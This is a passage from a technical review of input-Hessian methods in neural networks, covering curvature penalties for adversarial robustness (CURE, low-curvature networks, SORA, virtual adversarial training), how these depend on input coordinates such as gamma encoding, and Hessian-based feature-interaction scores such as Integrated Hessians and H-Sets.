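The attacks in the original experiments could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image by a small step to raise the loss, then brings any pixel that has left the allowed range back into it.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
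|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, attacked images | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-18, clean images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, attacked images | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |

A defence can score well by making gradients uninformative, so that gradient-based attacks fail to find errors that are still there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for this with longer attacks and one that uses no gradients, and found little change. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, tested the networks with AutoAttack, a harder test made up of a fixed set of four attacks. CURE's accuracy fell from 36.3% to 33.70% on the smaller network and from 41.4% to 38.50% on the larger. The accuracy of a standard adversarially trained network fell by a similar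 amount, from 47.04% to 44.04%, while several other defences lost more than 30 percentage points. CURE therefore did make the networks more robust, though less so than adversarial training.

Forms of adversarial training that need little compute have since achieved higher robust accuracy than CURE. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 42.43% accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with single-step attacks, though the network's accuracy on clean images was 79.81%, about three points below CURE's.

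Single-step training has a characteristic failure called catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs the network learns to resist the one-step attack used in training, while its accuracy against stronger attacks collapses to nearly zero. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, use curvature to predict this collapse. They compare the gradient at the starting image with the gradient at the attacked image, both of which training computes anyway. For a small step α in direction v, the cosine between them is approximately

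1 − (α²/2)‖(Hv)_⊥‖²/‖g‖²

where (Hv)_⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to the gradient g. In a CIFAR-10 run this cosine began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies against weak and strong attacks visibly diverged.

SORA also uses curvature to set the size of the attack step during training, but its loss contains no curvature penalty. If the loss bends downwards along the attack direction, its quadratic approximation has a peak, and the method aims for that peak instead of stepping past it. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, a network trained this way reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM, an earlier single-step method.

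### Curvature or gradient size

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that reduced curvature drives the robustness of adversarially trained networks. But CURE also changes the gradient, which independently affects robustness. Srinivas and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they tested methods that reduce one of the two much more than the other.

Their low-curvature networks (LCNNs) limit bending through the architecture. They replace the ReLU with a centred softplus,

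s₀(t) = (1/β) log((1 + e^{βt})/2)

which approaches the straight line t/2 as β tends to zero and the ReLU as β grows. Training learns β for each layer and penalizes large values. The networks also limit how much each linear layer can stretch its input. Nothing in this scheme requires computing a Hessian, so an epoch took about 160 seconds, compared with 500 for CURE and 100 for ordinary training.

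The comparison used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100. Normalized curvature is the average ratio of the Hessian norm to the gradient norm. The last two columns give accuracy after perturbations of length 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalized curvature | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.66 | 270.89 | 37.55% | 16.11% |
| LCNN | 22.04 | 69.50 | 39.72% | 17.66% |
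| Gradient penalty | 8.86 | 89.47 | 61.06% | 38.09% |
| LCNN and gradient penalty | 9.87 | 25.30 | 63.36% | 42.70% |
| CURE | 8.86 | 116.31 | 61.28% | 39.04% |
| Adversarial training | 7.99 | 63.79 | 64.70% | 44.98% |

The LCNN had about a quarter of the ordinary network's normalized curvature but was only about two points more accurate under attack. A penalty on the gradient alone did as well as CURE, and the two networks had the same average gradient norm. Smaller gradients can therefore explain most of CURE's benefit in this test. Low curvature helped once the gradient was small, especially against larger perturbations, as expected of a second-order effect. Adding the LCNN design to the gradient penalty raised accuracy under attack by 2.3 points for perturbations of length 0.1 and by 4.6 points for length 0.2. Curvature may have mattered more in the original CURE experiments, which allowed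 much larger perturbations, up to a length of about 1.7 for images scaled from 0 to 1.

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, varied only the activation function σ. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), the input Hessian is

H = W₁ᵀ diag(w₂ ⊙ σ″(W₁x)) W₁

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A smaller second derivative σ″ therefore allows less bending. In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, replacing the ReLU with SiLU, a smooth activation with low curvature, reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 33.21 points to 7.24. But the test accuracy itself went from 49.25% to 48.91%. The gap closed because the training accuracy fell.

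With low curvature, the final test accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 rose from 18.81% to 24.29%, but a ReLU network stopped at its best point reached 25.91%. Low curvature prevented the damage from training too long, but it did not make the network more robust than early stopping did.

### Which functions the penalty favours

If the full Frobenius penalty is zero throughout a connected region of input space, then H is zero there, so the gradient is constant and the loss is affine (a linear function plus a constant). Conversely, every affine loss has zero penalty. A penalty computed in coordinates y is instead zero for exactly the losses that are affine in y. Changing the coordinates of the penalty therefore changes which functions training favours, even if the data, the architecture and the attacks stay the same.

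A gradient penalty is zero for constant functions in every coordinate system, but its value for other functions depends on the coordinates.

Gamma encoding gives a concrete case. The sRGB curve is close to the power law L = s^2.2, where s is the stored value and L the light intensity. A loss aL that is linear in light has second derivative

d²(aL)/ds² = 2.2 × 1.2 × a s^0.2 = 2.64 a s^0.2

with respect to the stored value. A curvature penalty in stored values punishes this loss, while the same penalty in light does not. For a loss bs that is linear in stored values, the opposite holds.

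| Stored value s | Light L | Second derivative of aL with respect to s | Second derivative of bs with respect to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 1.67a | −623b |
| 0.5 | 0.218 | 2.30a | −2.62b |
| 1 | 1 | 2.64a | −0.25b |

The two penalties also weight pixels differently. The penalty computed in stored values weights dark and bright pixels about equally when the loss is linear in light. If the loss is instead linear in stored values, the penalty computed in light weights a pixel stored at 0.1 over 50,000 times as much as one stored at 0.5, because it squares the second derivative. This would push the network to rely less on dark pixels.

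Dividing by the gradient does not remove this dependence. Srinivas and colleagues build their bound on normalized curvature from the curvatures of the layers. In one dimension, for f(s) = f₂(f₁(s)), the exact relation is

f″/f′ = (f₂″/f₂′) f₁′ + f₁″/f₁′

If f₁ is a change of coordinates, the last term is the curvature of that change and does not depend on the network. For a loss linear in light intensity with slope a, the ratio is 1.2/s for any a, or 2.4 at mid-grey (s = 0.5). Normalization therefore removes the scale of the output but keeps the effect of the input coordinates.

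Gamma encoding would probably change CURE's penalty only slightly. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, the CURE network had an average gradient norm of 8.86 and an average Hessian norm of 979. If every pixel were mid-grey and images ran from 0 to 1, the gradient term could be at most about 2.4 × 8.86 ≈ 21, or 2% of the Hessian norm. The networks are still far from affine in either coordinate system, so the pressure to reduce their largest eigenvalues would be nearly the same in both. The choice of coordinates would matter more if training brought the curvature close to zero, or if the new coordinates mixed many pixels.

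### Confident predictions

The gradient term still matters when predictions are confident, because the gradient and the Hessian of the logistic loss shrink at the same rate. In a gamma-encoding example with a single pixel and the logit z = 2L + b, raising b makes the network more confident. With respect to the light L, the loss log(1 + e^{−z}) has slope −2(1 − p) and second derivative 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. Both contain the factor 1 − p. The transformation law gives the second derivative with respect to the stored value s, here at s = 0.5.

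| Probability p | Part from the tensor rule | Gradient term | Second derivative in s | Gradient term ÷ tensor part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.330 | −0.460 | −0.130 | −1.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.0363 | −0.0460 | −0.0097 | −1.27 |
| 0.999 | 0.00366 | −0.00460 | −0.00093 | −1.25 |

The gradient term is larger than the tensor part at every level of confidence. The loss curves upwards as a function of light and downwards as a function of the stored value. If SORA's rule for the attack step were applied to this example alone, it could shorten the step in stored values but would not shorten it in light. A steeper logit would reduce the ratio of the gradient term to the tensor part, but raising confidence by adding a constant to the logit would not.

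The squared penalty shrinks like (1 − p)² as p approaches 1, so images the network classifies confidently contribute little to it in any coordinates. Training with CURE therefore responds mostly to images the network is unsure about.

### The Gauss–Newton part and the remainder

For a network with several classes, the chain rule splits the loss Hessian into two parts:

H = AᵀMA + Σ_c (p_c − y_c) ∇²z_c

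As before, A is the Jacobian of the logits z_c, and M contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. The label y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the Gauss–Newton part, and the remainder contains the second derivatives of the logits with respect to the input.

The Gauss–Newton part has the same form as the Fisher matrix F, so it obeys the tensor rule. The remainder gains

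Σ_c (p_c − y_c) Σ_k (∂z_c/∂x_k) ∇²φ_k = Σ_k (∂ℓ/∂x_k) ∇²φ_k

which is the whole gradient term. All of the failure of the tensor rule is therefore in the remainder. In the one-pixel example, the logit is linear in light, so the remainder is zero there. In stored values the remainder is the gradient term in the table.

*Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* derives a related recursion for networks with branches and skip connections. As in the random tanh networks, each layer adds a gradient term to the remainder. A change of coordinates placed before the network acts as one more layer, so its second derivatives contribute to the remainder in the same way.

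The split also helps explain why CURE reduces gradients. If the logits are linear in the pixels, only the Gauss–Newton part is left. For two classes it is p(1 − p)aaᵀ, where a is the gradient of the logit, and its Frobenius norm is p(1 − p)‖a‖². A network can lower this norm by making its logit less steep, without becoming more linear.

### Virtual adversarial training

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda et al., 2017) penalizes changes in the predictions instead of the curvature of the loss. For each image x, the method searches for the perturbation r, of length at most ε, that maximizes the KL divergence between the predictions at x and x + r, then adds this divergence to the training loss. This requires no labels, so the method can also learn from unlabelled images.

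To second order, the divergence caused by a perturbation r equals ½rᵀFr, where F is the Fisher matrix. The worst perturbation of length ε is therefore ε times the unit eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue, and the penalty is about ½ε² times that eigenvalue. To find the eigenvector, the method starts with a random direction d, estimates Fd from a finite difference, scales the estimate to length 1 and uses it as the next d. One round was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, the error rate was 14.87%, compared with 18.56% when the same network was trained with random perturbations.

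F follows the tensor rule, so a given small change to an image has the same value of rᵀFr in every coordinate system. But a ball in one coordinate system is generally not a ball in another, so the set of allowed perturbations depends on the coordinates used to define it. Suppose a logit adds the light from two pixels, one stored at 1 and the other at 0.1. If the ball is defined in light intensity, the worst perturbation changes both intensities equally. If the ball is defined in stored values, the worst perturbation changes the bright pixel's stored value 16 times as much as the dark one's, and its light intensity about 250 times as much. Training would then protect almost exclusively against changes in the bright pixel.

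Miyato and colleagues call their method "parametrization invariant", referring to the network's weights. This is correct because the penalty depends only on the function that the weights compute. The invariance does not extend to the coordinates of the input.

In *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training*, Osada, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) chose perturbations from a ball in a generative model's code instead of a ball in pixel space. They encoded each image, perturbed the code, decoded it and compared the classifier's predictions for the original and decoded images. One of their generative models was Glow, a normalizing flow whose code is a full set of coordinates for the image. With the same classifier architecture, moving the ball from pixel space to Glow's code reduced the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 16.92% to 9.94% with 4,000 labelled images, and from 8.18% to 5.24%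 with all the labels.

The experiment shows that the coordinates in which the ball is defined can have a large effect on what a network learns. It doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity, for two reasons. Glow learned its code from the training images, so the code also brings in information about what realistic images look like. And a ball of fixed radius in the code corresponds to perturbations whose length in pixel space varies widely.

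Even an affine change of coordinates may affect the error rate. Miyato and colleagues reported an error rate of 14.18% for a larger network on the same task. According to Osada and colleagues, the original experiments whitened the CIFAR-10 images, a linear preprocessing step that removes correlations between pixel values and equalizes their variances. Rerunning the original code without whitening produced the 16.92% figure. Whitening adds no gradient term to the Hessian, but it changes which perturbations fit inside the ball. It also changes the network's training inputs, so the different perturbations may not explain the whole difference in error.

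### When the task fixes the coordinates

Computing these penalties in pixel values makes sense when the attacker's limit is also set in pixel values. Suppose an attacker can change each stored value in an image file by up to 8 levels. In terms of light intensity, the set of allowed images is a box with unequal sides, and replacing it with an equal-sided box would change the problem. Stored values also follow perceived brightness more closely than light intensity does, so a fixed change in stored value is a reasonable, if rough, limit on how visible an edit is. The pixel Hessian describes how the loss bends along straight segments from the original image to the allowed ones. Its dependence on coordinates is not a defect for this attacker, because the limit on the attack is defined in the same coordinates.

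Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, make the connection between the budget and the Hessian explicit. Let f(x) > 0 be the score of the predicted class minus that of the other class, and measure perturbations in the attacker's p-norm. The p-norm with p = 2 is ordinary length, and p = ∞ gives the largest change to any pixel. If δ changes the prediction, then for every radius R

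‖δ‖_p ≥ min{R, f(x)/(‖∇f(x)‖_q + ½R K_R)}

where 1/p + 1/q = 1. K_R is the largest value, within radius R of the image, of the Hessian's operator norm from p to q, which is the largest q-norm of Hv over vectors v with p-norm 1. Unlike the CURE theorem, this bound does not assume that the function is quadratic. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the resulting penalty gave more robust networks than a gradient penalty, but adversarial training was better for perturbations up to size 4. Mustafa and colleagues tested it only on this dataset and MNIST.

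CURE's penalty only partly matches the attacks it is meant to defend against. The attacks limit the change to each pixel separately, so the allowed changes form a box around the input. The Frobenius norm is based on Euclidean length, so it stays the same even under rotations that would change this box. Choosing the direction from the signs of the gradient brings the penalty closer to the attacks.

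The argument for pixel coordinates depends on what the attacker can change. Someone who shines a lamp on a road sign changes the light reaching the camera, so a limit on stored pixel values does not describe that attack well. Virtual adversarial training mainly aims to improve accuracy on ordinary test images, where there is no attacker whose limits could determine the coordinates. Osada and colleagues obtained better accuracy by restricting perturbations to a ball in other coordinates.

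Even with a fixed budget, how smooth a function is depends on the input coordinates. In *The Curvature Rate λ*, Poschl (2025) measures smoothness by how fast the input derivatives grow with their order, and describes the measure as parameterization-invariant. As with virtual adversarial training, the invariance holds for changes of coordinates on the weights, but not on the input. For example, the derivatives of e^{2x} double with each order, but in the coordinate y = eˣ the same function is y², whose derivatives are zero from the third order onwards.

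The same difficulty arises in interpretability, where many explanations of a prediction rely on the input gradient and users want them to stay similar when the image changes slightly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) compares several ways to achieve this, including adversarial training, smoother activations and explicit penalties on input derivatives. The penalties made training about four times slower. Srinivas and colleagues found that the relative change in the gradient after adding random noise was about ten times smaller in their low-curvature networks than in ordinary ones.

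An attacker's budget does not determine how to compare gradients at different images, even if it determines which images to compare. If a loss is linear in light, its gradient with respect to light is the same at every image, so the explanation is perfectly stable. The slope with respect to a stored pixel value s, however, is proportional to s^1.2, so brightening a pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the slope by 24%. The effect would be much smaller in the experiments by Srinivas and colleagues. The largest noise they used, of length 0.1, moves each of 3,072 pixel values by about 0.002 on average, which changes the slope at mid-grey by roughly 0.4%. Gamma encoding therefore cannot account for the tenfold difference.

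## Tests of feature-interaction scores built on the Hessian

Curvature penalties act on the whole input Hessian, whereas interaction scores use its off-diagonal entries, the mixed partials. A componentwise change of coordinates multiplies each mixed partial by the slopes of the coordinate maps for its two inputs, so a mixed partial that is zero stays zero. The effect of such a change on an interaction score therefore depends on how the score treats those two slopes.

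### From Integrated Gradients to Integrated Hessians

The mixed partial at a single input can miss an interaction completely. Janizek and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes exclusive-or (XOR), where the output is high when exactly one of two binary features is on and low otherwise. The trained network is flat around all four inputs, so its Hessian is close to zero at each, even though the effect of each feature depends entirely on the other.

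Their method, Integrated Hessians, starts from Integrated Gradients. This older method takes a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and divides the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features. Feature i receives

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

which is its displacement times its average slope along the straight line from the baseline. The shares add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

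IG_i is itself a function of x, so one can apply Integrated Gradients to it and ask how much of feature i's share is due to feature j. For j ≠ i, moving x_j moves each point on the line by a fraction α of the same amount, so

∂IG_i/∂x_j = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ α H_ij(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The second application evaluates this derivative at x′ + β(x − x′), multiplies it by x_j − x′_j and integrates over β. The result is the Integrated Hessians score:

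Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ H_ij(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

When i = j, the product rule also differentiates the factor x_i − x′_i, which adds a first-order part to the self-term:

(x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

The scores Γ_ij satisfy completeness at two levels. For a fixed i they add up to IG_i, and over all i and j they add up to f(x) − f(x′). The self-term Γ_ii, which Janizek and colleagues call the main effect of feature i, is IG_i minus the interactions Γ_ij with j ≠ i.

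The integrand depends only on the product t = αβ. If α and β are uniform on [0, 1], this product has density −log t, so with Δ = x − x′ the score becomes a single integral:

Γ_ij = Δ_iΔ_j ∫₀¹ (−t log t) H_ij(x′ + tΔ) dt

The weight −t log t integrates to 1/4 over the path and peaks at t ≈ 0.37. It is zero at both ends of the path, so the Hessian at the explained input has no weight.

The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ takes the same values as XOR at the four binary inputs. With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features a share of 0 at (1, 1), as it does at (0, 0). Integrated Hessians splits each feature's share at (1, 1) into a main effect of 0.5 and an interaction of −0.5. The trained XOR network also has a negative interaction when both features are on, because the path from the baseline crosses the region where the function bends.

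### The product x₁x₂ in two coordinate systems

For f = x₁x₂, with baseline (1, 1) and input (2, 3), the displacements are 1 and 2 and the mixed partial is 1 everywhere, so the interaction score is Γ₁₂ = 1 × 2 × 1/4 = 0.50. In logarithmic coordinates, the displacements are log 2 and log 3, and the mixed partial is 6^t at fraction t of the path. Integrating then gives Γ₁₂ ≈ 0.46.

| | In x | In log x |
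|---|---|---|
| Mixed partial at the input | 1 | 6 |
| Interaction Γ₁₂ | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Main effect of feature 1 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Main effect of feature 2 | 2.50 | 2.61 |
| Total, counting Γ₁₂ twice | 5 | 5 |

The total is 5 in both columns because completeness requires it to equal f(2, 3) − f(1, 1). The raw mixed partial grows sixfold, while the integrated score falls by only 8%. Each displacement in the new coordinates is roughly the old displacement divided by the slope φ_i′, and the mixed partial is multiplied by exactly these slopes, so they cancel to leading order in the integrated score.

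The remaining 8% comes from the path. A straight line in logarithms is the curve γ(t) = (2^t, 3^t) in the original features. For any componentwise change, the chain rule turns the score in the new coordinates into

Γ̃_ij = ∫₀¹ (−t log t) γ_i′(t) γ_j′(t) H_ij(γ(t)) dt

The gradient term is absent because it affects only the diagonal of the Hessian. On the straight path in x, the two speeds are 1 and 2, so their product is always 2. On the logarithmic path, the product rises from 0.76 to 4.57. Its unweighted average is 2.12, slightly above 2, but the weight is greater in the first half, where the speeds are lower.

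When the mixed partial is constant, the gap between the two scores stays modest even over longer distances. For the input (20, 30), the score is 137.8 in x and about 120 in logarithms, a difference of 13%. The gap can be much larger when the mixed partial varies, because the two paths pass through different inputs. For the input (2, 3), the path in x has its midpoint at (1.5, 2), and the path in logarithms at about (1.41, 1.73). An interaction confined to a small neighbourhood of (1.5, 2) would therefore contribute to the score in x but not to the score in logarithms.

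The same reasoning applies to interactions between two words in a sentence, which Janizek and colleagues score by computing Γ for every pair of components from the two word embeddings and adding the results. An invertible linear change within each word's embedding keeps straight paths straight, so it doesn't change this sum. A nonlinear change within each embedding again affects the sum only by changing the path.

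### Replacement differences

One can also measure an interaction without derivatives, by replacing features with their baseline values. For the product, the replacement difference is

f(2, 3) − f(2, 1) − f(1, 3) + f(1, 1) = 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2

This is the effect of changing both features together minus the effects of changing each one alone. No componentwise change of coordinates alters it, because relabelling the features doesn't change the four inputs or the network's outputs for them.

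The replacement difference is also the integral of the mixed partial over the whole rectangle between baseline and input. When the coordinates change, the change in area exactly cancels the two slopes in the mixed partial. Integrated Hessians integrates along a single line through the rectangle, so the slopes cancel only approximately.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, call this quantity the pairwise synergy and extend it to groups of any size. They prove that synergies are the only full account of interactions that satisfies four axioms. The most important axiom requires a group of features to have zero interaction if varying them has no effect while all other features stay at the baseline.

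With more than two features, a pairwise score must specify what the other features are doing. The Shapley interaction index, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, write it, is a weighted average of replacement differences:

I(i, j) = Σ_S P(S) [f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)]

Here S runs over sets of other features, and f(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. If m is the number of other features, the weight is P(S) = |S|!(m − |S|)!/(m + 1)!. With one other feature, the index gives weight 1/2 each to the difference with that feature absent and the difference with it present. The Shapley–Taylor index uses 2/3 and 1/3. Both indices average differences that componentwise coordinate changes do not affect, so they are invariant too.

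This invariance requires the baseline to be the same input in both coordinate systems, and common ways of choosing a baseline can break that condition. Averaging incomes in dollars gives a different baseline from averaging their logarithms and converting the result back to dollars. An all-zeros baseline means an income of $0 if income is measured in dollars, $1 if it is measured in log dollars, and the mean income if it is standardized. Averaging the scores over baselines drawn from the training data avoids the problem, because each baseline is then a real record and therefore the same input in both coordinate systems.

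Shapley-type indices take a lot of computation, since the number of sets S doubles with every added feature. Janizek and colleagues timed a version that samples only 200 sets. They estimated that it would take about 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. Integrated Hessians became the faster method as the number of features grew, because a graphics processor can compute the whole Hessian in parallel.

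### Interactions counted as main effects

For the product x₁x₂, the two off-diagonal scores of Integrated Hessians add up to 1, only half of the synergy. The other half goes to the main effects. If u and v are the displacements from the baseline, then f = 1 + u + v + uv. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that Integrated Hessians divides a monomial in the displacements according to its exponents. If the exponents m_i add up to M, a pair receives 2m_im_j/M² of the monomial and each main effect receives m_i²/M². Here uv = 2, so the pair gets 1 and each main effect gets an extra 0.5, which is why the main effects in x were 1.5 and 2.5 rather than 1 and 2.

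Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, treat this leakage of interaction into main effects as a defect. In their example, f = x₁ + x₁x₂² with baseline zero, the second feature has no effect unless the first is present. Yet Integrated Hessians assigns 4/9 of the term x₁x₂² to the second feature's main effect, 1/9 to the first feature's and only 4/9 to the pair.

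The exponents behind these fractions depend on how the features are recorded. Suppose x₂ is the side of a square field and a data set lists its area y₂ = x₂² instead. The interacting term becomes x₁y₂, and the division becomes 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. (This relabelling is not smoothly invertible at exactly zero, but a baseline slightly above zero gives almost the same fractions.)

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's argument for gradient-based methods depends on the choice of coordinates. They compare two ways of attributing x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at the input (2, 2). The Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a feature over all orders in which the features can be added, gives each feature half the credit. They consider this unsophisticated and prefer Integrated Gradients, which gives 100/101 to the first feature. But if the first feature were recorded as y₁ = x₁¹⁰⁰, Integrated Gradients would also give each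 feature half. Unlike the Shapley value, it uses the function's shape along each feature, which a componentwise change of coordinates can alter.

Baniecki and colleagues propose a method that avoids the leakage. It holds feature i at its actual value and measures how the attribution of i changes as other features are added, which gives separate scores for the effect of j on i and of i on j. For two features, the scores add up to the replacement difference if the attribution method is the Shapley value or Integrated Gradients, so their sum is invariant. With gradient × input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, the two scores for x₁ + x₁x₂² instead add up to three times the replacement difference. The individual scores also depend on the method. For x₁x₂, Integrated Gradients splits the total of 2 into 1 and 1 in the coordinates x, but into 0.93 and 1.07 in logarithmic coordinates.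 The Shapley value gives 1 and 1 in both.

### Changes that mix features

Replacement differences lose their invariance once new coordinates combine old features. Describe the same inputs by their sum s = x₁ + x₂ and difference d = x₁ − x₂. Up to scale, this is the 45° rotation that removed the mixed partial of x₁x₂, which is now (s² − d²)/4. The baseline is now s = 2, d = 0 and the input is s = 5, d = −1. The Integrated Hessians interaction is 0, and so is the replacement difference:

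6 − 6.25 − 0.75 + 1 = 0

The total change is still 5, but it now consists of main effects of 5.25 for the sum s and −0.25 for the difference d. The replacement difference changed because resetting s to its baseline while keeping d produces the input (0.5, 1.5), which the earlier calculation did not use.

Tables of real data contain such combinations. For example, lenders often use the ratio of debt to income as a feature. A risk score that depends only on this ratio has no interactions if the table lists the ratio and income, but it generally has an interaction between debt and income if the table lists those two instead.

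### Benchmarks with known interactions

To test whether Integrated Hessians finds the right interactions, Janizek and colleagues generated data with known interactions. Each input had ten independent features drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label was a weighted sum of interactions between 20 pairs of features, chosen at random from the 45 possible pairs. They repeated the experiment with five types of interaction: tanh(x_i + x_j), cos(x_i + x_j), x_ix_j, max(x_i, x_j) and min(x_i, x_j). A three-layer ReLU network trained on these data explained over 99% of the label's variance.

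The team then ranked the interactions with each scoring method. They multiplied the interactions in the labels by random noise, one after another in ranked order, and retrained the network five times at each step. The error should rise fastest for a method that ranks the largest interactions first. Integrated Hessians beat the raw Hessian and two methods that use the network's internal structure. According to the paper's main text, it outperformed every other method on every interaction type, but according to the appendix, it tied with the sampled Shapley interaction index.

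A second test used five features and all ten pairs, with coefficient magnitudes from 1 to 10. It measured the rank correlation between scores and true interactions, both for individual inputs and after averaging the absolute scores over all inputs.

| Rank correlation with the truth | Products, single inputs | Products, averaged | Max and min, single inputs | Max and min, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
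| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 | 1.000 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 | 1.000 |
| Raw Hessian | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 | 1.000 |

For products, the raw Hessian fails on single inputs because it leaves out the feature values. If the label contains cx_ix_j, the mixed partial is the constant c, but the true contribution is cx_ix_j, whose sign varies from input to input. Multiplying the mixed partial by the two feature values would recover the contribution exactly. So on products, the advantage of Integrated Hessians comes from the displacement factors rather than the integral. These factors also cancel the slopes in a change of coordinates.

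The low correlations for max and min may partly reflect how the true interaction was defined. If a term's whole value counts as its interaction, max(3, −1) contributes 3. But its replacement difference relative to a baseline of zero is 3 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 0, because replacing the second feature's −1 with 0 doesn't change the maximum, whether the first feature is 3 or 0.

Neither test can reveal coordinate dependence, because the formula for the labels uses the same features as the scores. Revealing it would require expressing some features in different coordinates, keeping the network's predictions fixed and recomputing the scores. All five interaction types also disappear when a pair of features is described by its sum and difference. For example, max(x_i, x_j) is half the sum plus half the absolute difference.

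When the interactions are products, the label is a quadratic form xᵀCx, and a single rotation removes all 20 of them. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of C, the label is a sum of squares, so the correct answer would be that no features interact. Rotating independent standard normal features leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the input data give no reason to prefer the original features to the rotated ones. The benchmark shows that Integrated Hessians recovers the interactions among a list of features that the experimenters supplied.

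### Thresholds on raw Hessian entries

*H-Sets* (April 2026) uses Hessian entries without displacement factors. For each region found by an image-segmentation model, it starts from the pixel value with the highest Integrated Gradients score and adds every pixel value whose mixed partial with it exceeds 0.5. It then repeats the search from the new members until the set reaches the limit, which is 2,000 pixel values for ImageNet. A separate step uses only first derivatives to assign importance to each set.

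The paper defines an interaction as a failure of additivity, meaning that the function is not a sum of parts that each leave out one of the features. Every componentwise change of coordinates preserves this property, but even a change of units can alter whether a pair passes the threshold of 0.5. Suppose a pair of pixel values has a mixed partial of 4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing the values by a standard deviation of 0.25 reduces the mixed partial to 0.25, so the pair fails the test. On a scale from 0 to 255, the mixed partial is about 0.00006. A nonlinear change such as gamma encoding also alters which pairs rank highest, and the method uses this ranking to extend a set.

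The published results depend little on the threshold. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.8 on ImageNet left the sparsity of the explanations between 0.95 and 0.96. A faithfulness score, which measures how much the output drops when the most important pixels are replaced, stayed between 0.37 and 0.41. Raising the threshold eightfold selects the same pairs as rescaling all pixel values by a factor of about 2.8, so moderate changes of units should have little effect on the results.

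But this stability across thresholds also makes it less clear how much the Hessian contributes. The sets probably reach their size limit at every threshold tested, since raising the limit from 250 to 5,000 lowered the sparsity from 0.99 to 0.85. The starting point mattered more than the threshold. Choosing the starting point at random within the regions, instead of by Integrated Gradients, reduced the faithfulness score from 0.26 to 0.17 for a ResNet on ImageNet and from 0.65 to 0.50 for a VGG network on bird photographs. A version that fills each set with the pixels nearest the starting point would be a useful comparison.

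*H-Sets* also lists implementation invariance among its axioms, meaning that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same explanation. Like virtual adversarial training's invariance to the weights, this axiom concerns the network's internals, not input coordinates. Smoothing the ReLU can violate it. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by c > 0 and dividing its output by c does not change the function it computes, but with softplus it has the same effect as replacing β by cβ. Two ReLU networks that compute the same function can therefore have different Hessians once smoothed. The smoothing curve in *H-Sets* has the same problem, and so does Integrated Hessians when applied to a smoothed ReLU network.

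### Ranking the features first

Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, put all features on a common scale before taking derivatives. Their method, FFCA, standardizes each feature and then replaces each value with its rank in the data, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They write that this "standardizes the coordinate system in which derivatives are measured". FFCA then gives each feature four scores, computed over the data set. Impact is the mean absolute slope, Volatility is the variance of the slope, Non-linearity is the mean absolute second derivative, and Interaction is the sum of the mean absolute mixed partials with all other features.

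Ranks have a real advantage. Incomes have the same order in dollars and in logarithms, so every increasing relabelling of a feature leads to the same rank coordinates. In exchange, the scores depend on the distribution of the data. If a feature has density p(x), its rank u satisfies du/dx = p, and the transformation law gives

∂²f̃/∂u² = (1/p²) ∂²f/∂x² − (p′/p³) ∂f/∂x

The last part is the gradient term, and it vanishes for every function only if the density is flat.

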